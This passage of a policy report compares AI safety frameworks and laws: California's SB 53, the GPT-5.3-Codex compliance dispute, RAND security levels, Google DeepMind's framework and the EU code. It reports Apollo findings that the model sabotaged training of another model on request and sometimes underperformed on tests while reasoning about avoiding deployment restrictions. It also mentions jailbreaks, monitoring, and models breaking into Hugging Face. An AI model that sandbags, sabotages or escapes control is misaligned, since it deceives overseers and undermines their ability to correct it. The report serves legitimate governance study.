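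Lowering the limit would be fairly easy. The revenue test already shields small companies from the framework duty and the fines, so a limit of 10^25 would mostly add models from companies that can afford the paperwork. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the limit. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and Kaplan's remark about mistaken public estimates suggests they currently can't.

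Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This design also ties fixed requirements to successive levels, but it defines the levels by a quantity that is easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of computing operations misses, but it excludes what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and coding.

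### Where American policy is heading

California may go beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" on 18 November 2026. New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the RAISE Act, charge large developers for its costs and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks, but its power to add reporting requirements doesn't obviously let it order a developer to strengthen its safeguards.

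The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

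Those standards could specify particular measures or merely require each company to have a process. Either would give auditors something to check besides a written argument. An auditor who tested whether safeguards were running might have found the 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. Judging whether the classifiers were good enough is harder and would need auditors with the authority to call a company's safeguards inadequate.

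Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it doesn't fix safeguards in advance. A developer would face a regulator that could block its model, which California and New York cannot do now. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a duty to convince, since a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model and could not wait to be sued. The developer's argument would matter more if the regulator judged each case on its evidence than if it published fixed criteria.

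The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, relies less on documents. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see more than the companies' published frameworks show. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits would be fixed in advance, but they would not specify which safeguards developers must use. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, roughly the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

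## GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over a developer's own rule

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over how to read one line in OpenAI's safety policy.

### Capability levels inside a developer's protocol

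The policy was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote it for itself, as a developer does under the single-trigger design, but organized it by capability level, as in the other design. The framework tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

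| Ability | High | Safeguards OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps people with basic training to create known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before public release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for public release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Attacks many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance |
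| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

Safeguards against misalignment protect against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers or works against them. Only the cybersecurity row mentions them.

For a Critical model, every row requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard", which OpenAI had not yet written.

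The High safeguards are less fixed than the table suggests. OpenAI is most specific about security, where its requirements include multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. For misuse and misalignment, it lists the kinds of claim it might make and the evidence that could support them, but warns that the list is not a definitive checklist. In general, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard "super vague".

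The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders chosen by the company's leadership, judges whether the safeguards pass that test. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. The capability levels therefore determine when OpenAI must make a safety argument and which dangers it must cover, but the company decides how strong the argument must be.

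### A precautionary High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests, including one in which it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. The simulations had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, so a good score didn't prove that the model was High. But OpenAI couldn't rule that out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

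Most of the new safeguards dealt with misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to monitor conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. It also withheld full API access at launch, Fortune (2026) reported.

Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against one of the classifiers and found six that worked on every test question. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided it could release the model despite these results, because a successful attacker would still face other layers of defence and the company could patch the vulnerabilities. The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

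That conclusion may have been right, but the test is so loose that jailbreaks alone could hardly show OpenAI had failed it. The Midas Project instead based its accusation on the more definite requirement for misalignment safeguards.

### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disclosed in the system card that it monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact. It admitted that this would not prevent harm from internal deployment well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company argues that its safeguards are sufficient. It added in a note that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. Readers might think that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human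 direction.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone triggered the requirement and that the safeguards seemed to be missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

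The office of California's Attorney General told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI, but would not say whether it was investigating.

### What the rule required

OpenAI's requirement concerned large-scale use inside the company, so the alleged breach was in how OpenAI's own staff used the model. In its defense, OpenAI relied on the words "in conjunction with", which appear next to the requirement, in a column describing the risk. It did not argue that the internal use was too small for the requirement to apply.

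| Passage in the framework | If every High cyber model needs the safeguards | If only autonomous ones do |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Fits, because the column has no other condition | The reader has to bring in a condition from the next column |
| The risk column warns that models able to get past OpenAI's controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could undermine its handling of other risks | Explains one reason for the safeguards | Fits, because this is the risk the safeguards address |
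| A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Fits if the entry covers all such models | Fits if the entry covers only models already found to be autonomous |
| An appendix lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model lacks autonomy | Fits, because a High model can then pass on this ground | Leaves the option with almost no purpose |

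OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards are meant to prevent sabotage, and a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to carry it out, so requiring them could waste effort. The risk column supports this view of what OpenAI intended.

The critics' reading still fits the text better. OpenAI wrote that each capability threshold has its own safeguards, and the threshold for High in cybersecurity doesn't mention autonomy. The appendix is also hard to explain on OpenAI's reading, because if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model could satisfy it by lacking that autonomy.

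Other readers agreed with the critics. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, so her account comes from one side of the dispute, but anyone can check the documents' wording.

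The two readings differ mainly in what OpenAI had to prove, which matters a great deal when the tests are poor. Critics thought OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing, with adequate tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. OpenAI thought it had no obligation until it found that the model was autonomous.

### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI said in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

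Other results in the same document are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular gave the model a set of attacks with many stages and changing conditions, it solved none of them. In some of Irregular's other tests, the model gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

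OpenAI's definitions also make its position awkward. It defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyber-attack, through a long series of actions without human direction. Yet it had treated the model as High partly because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. The two abilities differ because an automated attack can be short and long-range autonomy can include tricking people. But if OpenAI can't rule out automated attacks, it will struggle to rule out long-range autonomy.

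When OpenAI was unsure about the model's cyber skills, it assumed the model had them. It was also unsure about the model's autonomy, but there it said it had no evidence of the ability and did not apply the safeguards. If it had taken the same precaution on autonomy, even its own reading of the rule would have required the safeguards.

Part of the difficulty went back to April 2025, when OpenAI stopped tracking autonomy as a main risk category. In version 2, it moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics because it thought the threat was not yet well enough understood. Mowshowitz worried in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this approach would postpone dealing with such dangers "until too late", though he was discussing persuasion, another risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking. By February 2026, OpenAI was making a safeguard depend on an ability that it could not reliably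 measure.

GPT-5.3-Codex may well have lacked long-range autonomy. The published evidence is too weak to establish it.

### Whether the model was safe enough

The danger from GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how likely it was to sabotage OpenAI's work or escape its control, and on whether anyone would have stopped it. Knowing whether OpenAI followed its own rule is not enough to judge that danger.

Some evidence was reassuring. For five months, OpenAI had been monitoring models used inside the company, and it said the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour, similar to those of earlier models.

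Apollo also found that the model was much better at sabotage when told to attempt it. In tests where it had to damage another model through further training, for example by inserting a hidden flaw, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The tests used short tasks in a simple setting and did not measure whether the model could hide what it had done. Still, Apollo warned that the improvement might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's case for leaving out the misalignment safeguards was such an argument.

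The risk was probably low, mostly because the model showed little sign of harmful intent. But Apollo also found that it sometimes deliberately underperformed in tests, in some cases while reasoning about how to avoid restrictions on its deployment. This makes its good behaviour under observation weaker evidence of low risk.

SB 53 would not require a court to settle this dispute, but a court that accepted OpenAI's reading might have to decide whether the model was autonomous. Gallagher points out that no independent body resolves such disputes before a release, so the developer interprets its own rule when it has the most to lose from a strict interpretation.

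### A binding framework with fewer fixed duties

OpenAI said in February that it would make its intended meaning explicit in future versions. In May, it published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now names as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, while the new document would describe how its practices met legal requirements.

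The new framework has three tiers of cyber risk, and the upper two closely match High and Critical. It does not assign particular safeguards to each tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will document why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail. This makes the framework more of a risk argument than a set of fixed safeguards for each level, although OpenAI still decides whether the argument succeeds.

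According to Gallagher, Anthropic had done something similar just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate compliance framework with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. A company is harder to sue if it keeps its detailed promises in a voluntary document and its general ones in the legal document. Anyone repeating the February accusation under OpenAI's new framework would have much less specific wording to cite.

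There may be good reasons for having two documents. For instance, the Preparedness Framework covers models regardless of their training compute, while SB 53 applies only above a compute threshold. But after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, having two documents makes the law less likely to hold OpenAI to the kind of specific rule that outsiders were able to check.

### The first Critical model

After a security incident in July 2026, several AI safety experts argued that an internal OpenAI model might already have met the Critical definition, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that month. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed earlier models, including its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not specifically mention the unreleased model involved in the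 incident.

In the same statement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, the top level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, still described the update as future work. OpenAI was therefore working out safeguards for Critical after it had a model that might belong there. Anthropic had risked the same situation with ASL-4.

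The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown. OpenAI was again interpreting its own rule, and it could say that it had complied because it was specifying safeguards as the work continued. A reader who took "halt" to mean stopping all development would disagree.

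By 18 August, OpenAI had made its internal safeguards much stricter than they were in February, without first settling what the old rule meant. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and expected teams to stop the activity if they could not dismiss a high-priority alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

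It is less clear who inside OpenAI was checking the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

### From levels to safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". Under such a rule, starting or continuing a training run would trigger the requirement, so a developer could not avoid it by finding that its model was below High or lacked autonomy.

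OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups the company's safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after public release. If OpenAI applies the internal deployment safeguards to every frontier model its staff use, it will no longer need to establish that a model is autonomous before guarding against it.

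## Google DeepMind and the European code: fixed security measures beside argued safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was most specific about security and left much more to argument on misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind and the European Union similarly say a good deal in advance about how developers should protect a model's weights, but let developers argue that their other safeguards are good enough. Both refer to a scale of security levels from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

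### RAND's five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection that would probably stop it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
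|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
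| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing protects data inside special hardware even while a program is using it.

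RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins, to decide which security level each defence belonged in. Experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then generally placed the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Eight of the 38 attacks were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. A company that wants to keep out criminals but not states can postpone the defences against those eight.

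The scale matches each type of attacker to a list of measures, but only expert opinion supports the matches. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limiting the rate of outgoing data, the most unusual of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others considered it ineffective and very disruptive. RAND warned that its lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

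### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A commercial model has to be online to serve customers, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an online system against a determined, capable state. Companies would need new equipment, such as tamper-resistant devices that hold the weights and let other machines use them only through a narrow interface. They would probably also need help from national security agencies. RAND had left out measures that required novel research or might prove impossible, so the main obstacles were development work, money and cooperation.

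In March 2026, SL5 was still a goal for 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements that companies must start on years ahead, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. The draft would keep model weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Any large transfer between enclaves would have to go on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

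### How Google DeepMind matches security to capability

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets five main capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, and recommends a security level for each.

| Critical capability level | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with CBRN weapons | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
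| Helps with high-impact cyber-attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt, and stronger security would slow innovation |
| Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the weights alone are only part of what produces the speed-up |
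| Can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

Google created Level 2+ by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. This protection may include background checks, simulated attacks by advanced hackers and a round-the-clock response team. Earlier versions of the framework recommended SL2 alone for misuse risks. The change fills an important gap, because RAND does not count insiders among the attackers SL2 should stop but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

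The table binds Google only loosely. Google adopts RAND's security goals but expressly excludes the measures RAND lists under them, so "level 3" means roughly the protection of SL3 without committing Google to any particular control. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges its security "adequate", for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If several companies used that test, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve. Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

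The level for models that accelerate AI research also has a timing problem. A model reaches it only when someone "has" used it to speed up progress substantially, and by then the weights have existed for some time, perhaps under weaker security. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to get advance warning, and where it sets them matters more for this level than for any other in the framework.

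Specialists also disagree about how much security is needed when AI can automate AI research. Google recommends level 4 for a model that can automate its research teams. Thiergart and colleagues say a laboratory close to fully automating AI research is a primary use case for SL5. They run a project to make SL5 possible, which may incline them to see a need for it, but Google's choice also reflects the cost of stronger security.

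### One critical capability level in full

Suppose Google had built Heron, the invented model from the first section, and was about to release it for the first time. Google DeepMind would proceed roughly as follows for CBRN weapons.

1. Staff run early warning evaluations, giving the model the kind of tools and computing power that real users could add.
2. If Heron passes the alert threshold, internal and external experts judge how close it is to the critical level. If they find it is still distant and the risk acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold.
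3. If Heron has reached the critical level, Google applies security level 2+ to the weights or explains to itself why something else is adequate. This is a condition for further development as well as release.
4. Staff build deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and verifying users, and then attack them to see how well they hold.
5. Staff assess the remaining risk and write a safety case.
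6. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only then can Google release the model widely.
7. After release, Google may revise the safety case if incidents or other evidence undermine it.

A reader can look up the framework's answer for step 3 before Heron exists. For step 5, the framework lists considerations: how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other public models can already do. A rival's equally capable model with weaker safeguards counts in favour of release. This is the marginal risk argument again, but Google names no equivalent of the approval that Anthropic needs from its board and trust.

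In a safety case, Google DeepMind can argue either that a model lacks the ability to cause harm or that red-teaming has shown its safeguards to be sufficient, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Heron has reached the critical level, so only the second argument is available. Real attackers may put in more effort than the testers, so the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately weakened filters.

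Such tests can measure how difficult it is to get dangerous help, but Shah and colleagues admit that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to the overall risk. If a jailbreak takes a skilled tester 50 hours, Google still doesn't know how many dangerous people would spend that long on one, or how far they would get afterwards. Google has to use judgement on both questions in its safety case, and the case's conclusion probably depends mostly on those judgements.

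Google also has a lower threshold for CBRN weapons, called a tracked capability level, where it expects "significant but not severe" harm. The framework requires no safety case below the critical level, so how much Google must prove depends on the difference between "significant" and "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, points out that the framework never explains this difference. The reviewer welcomed the lower thresholds and the stronger security, but found that Google does not say who can block a release or when outsiders would see the evidence.

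### What the European code leaves to the developer

The EU's AI Act begins with a compute trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below it but well above the European one. A developer can try to rebut the EU's presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so the exact threshold is less important.

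The Act's duties for these models are general, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a detailed way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

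A signatory writes two documents. The first is a framework for all its models. For each of four risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation), the framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will reach the next one. The code therefore requires every signatory to tie safeguards to capability tiers, but each company chooses its own tiers and need only outline the safeguards.

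The second document, the Model Report, is a risk argument about a particular model. Before release, the developer must give:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin it used
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- every safeguard, how it meets the code and where its limits lie
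- available reports from outside evaluators.

These duties are much heavier than California's. The code allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The signatory must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or the signatory searched early for evaluators and found none qualified.

The European code lets developers choose their deployment safeguards, which must be "appropriate" and robust enough against jailbreaks and similar attacks. It lists eight kinds, including filters, refusal training and gradual release, but only as examples. A developer could use none of them and still comply if it justified its choice.

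### When a developer may substitute another security measure

The code treats security differently. Its appendix sets 25 objectives and attaches specific measures to each.

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of the devices and places that hold them |
| Prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or transit | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with keys on a dedicated security chip |
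| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Explicit authorisation for people and programs, checked at least every six months |
| Protect weights from insiders | Background checks on anyone who might reasonably get access |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes that isolate the model and the code it runs |
| Detect malicious activity | Intrusion detection tools on all networks and devices |

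A developer may replace any of these measures without getting permission first, for instance because they don't suit its systems. The alternative must achieve the same objective, and the developer must justify the change in its Model Report. For example, a company that keeps its encryption keys in a different kind of secure hardware would have to explain why unauthorised people still can't read the weights.

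This arrangement avoids some of the trouble Anthropic had with its 2023 list, because the rule stays valid even if a measure goes out of date. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, also knows what to review. Its staff can check that the listed measures exist if a company uses them, or read the company's specific argument if it doesn't.

How strict the test is depends on the wording of the objective. Some objectives call for "prevention", a demanding standard, but others require only "reduction of the risk", and almost any sensible alternative reduces a risk a little. The code also requires the measures together to meet a Security Goal that names the attackers the developer intends to stop, but the developer writes that goal. It must cover insiders and non-state outsiders and take account of the model's present and expected abilities, but it must cover state attackers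 only if they count as "other expected threat actors".

Even so, a signatory could not easily narrow its protection against insiders the way Anthropic did in May 2025, because the code requires the security goal to cover insider threats and lists measures against them.

A model is exempt from these security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes good sense, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model.

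### What the AI Office can do, and has done

Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The office can ask for more samples of test results than the Model Report contains. The code does not require developers to wait for the office's approval before releasing a model, but they know that a regulator with real powers may read their safety argument.

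Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million, whereas California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Mätzler is probably more reliable on the date, as a lawyer writing for a professional association.

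On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those accounts describe requests and warnings, but they don't describe the Commission telling a developer that its risk argument is unsound.

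The regulator also depends on what developers tell it. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of it from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, in a Chinese-language report for Yicai).

### Why security gets the list

One possible reason is that security teams know their attackers. Criminal groups and intelligence agencies were stealing files long before anyone trained a language model, so RAND could rank them without knowing what a given model can do. This explains the lower levels well, but SL4 and SL5 less well, because the experts disagreed about what even present-day states can do at those levels. Developers also know something about the people who might misuse a model, and write detailed descriptions of novices who want help with a pathogen. But they can't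 predict which questions those people will need to ask a new model, or which tricks will get it to answer.

Established standards also make it easier to write a fixed list of security measures. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an addition to a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and RAND's SL3 includes compliance with an existing federal standard. No comparable catalogue exists for jailbreak defences. But developers don't have to adopt a list even when good standards exist. Google could have adopted RAND's measures but took only the goals. RAND also noted that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements.

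Auditors can check that a classifier is running, just as they can check that staff use multi-factor authentication. This weakens the argument for fixing security measures, but not safeguards, on the grounds that auditors can check them. A simple rule requiring classifiers on all traffic would have made Anthropic's 11-month gap a breach. Auditors have more trouble judging whether either kind of measure works. RAND's experts agreed more readily on which security measures to include than on which provide most of the protection.

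Two other differences seem more important to me. First, security protects the model's weights, which hardly anyone has a good reason to copy, so a company can forbid copying and accept some inconvenience. A deployment safeguard has to let a vaccine researcher through and stop a poisoner who asks a similar question. Second, a deployment safeguard has to suit the way the developer releases the model. A filter on a company's servers has no effect on a model that users run on their own machines, which may be why the European code makes filters optional.

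Security measures and deployment safeguards also differ in how long they take to put in place. A developer can retrain a classifier in days or weeks, but secure buildings and new chips take years. If it waits until a model is dangerous to decide what security it needs, it will be too late. It therefore has to commit to a security level early, even if the level is partly a guess, but it can leave more of its deployment safeguards until it has a model to test.

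Alignment is harder still, because the possible attacker is the model itself and its abilities change with each generation. No record of past attacks shows what a future model will try. Developers can list safeguards in advance mainly where the problem resembles ordinary security. The code's sandboxes are one example. Another is the proposal by Shah and colleagues to treat a possibly misaligned model like an untrusted employee, with monitoring and limited access. Google uses RAND's security levels for models that might copy themselves out of its systems, but acknowledges that RAND did not design the levels for that. To judge whether a model has harmful goals, Google relies on periodic assessments of its behaviour, while the European code relies on the developer's justification.

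### How specific the companies are

All twelve company policies that METR compared include provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but counting provisions makes the policies look more alike than they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the substance of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

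Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them, including security and deployment safeguards | 21% | 54% |
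| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a strict standard. Nuclear engineers had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, while AI developers are writing rules for dangers that haven't happened yet. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grading involves subjective judgement, that it records whether a company made a commitment but not how good the commitment is, and that a company may do more or less than it has written. The grading also predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies.

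The companies' weaknesses are more informative than their ranking. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them, and used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Unless a company gives that tolerance as a number, or at least describes it clearly, nobody can tell whether its "appropriate" safeguards are strong enough, and its safety case has no fixed standard to meet. Measuring against competitors, as Google does, makes the standard even less fixed.

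Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to list reliable safeguards against a misaligned model. Vagueness about governance is easier to avoid, since naming the person who can stop a release requires no new science. Yet the gap between the median and the best practices was widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

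## Bank capital rules and the Nimrod aircraft: when the regulated party writes the analysis

AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, too short a time to learn how accurate their own assessments of catastrophic risk are. Bank capital rules and military aircraft safety rules have longer records. Many large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and researchers can compare the models' predictions with the loans that went bad. Britain's Ministry of Defence required safety cases for its aircraft, and after a Nimrod caught fire in 2006, investigators could compare its safety case with the aircraft itself.

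### One loan under two rules

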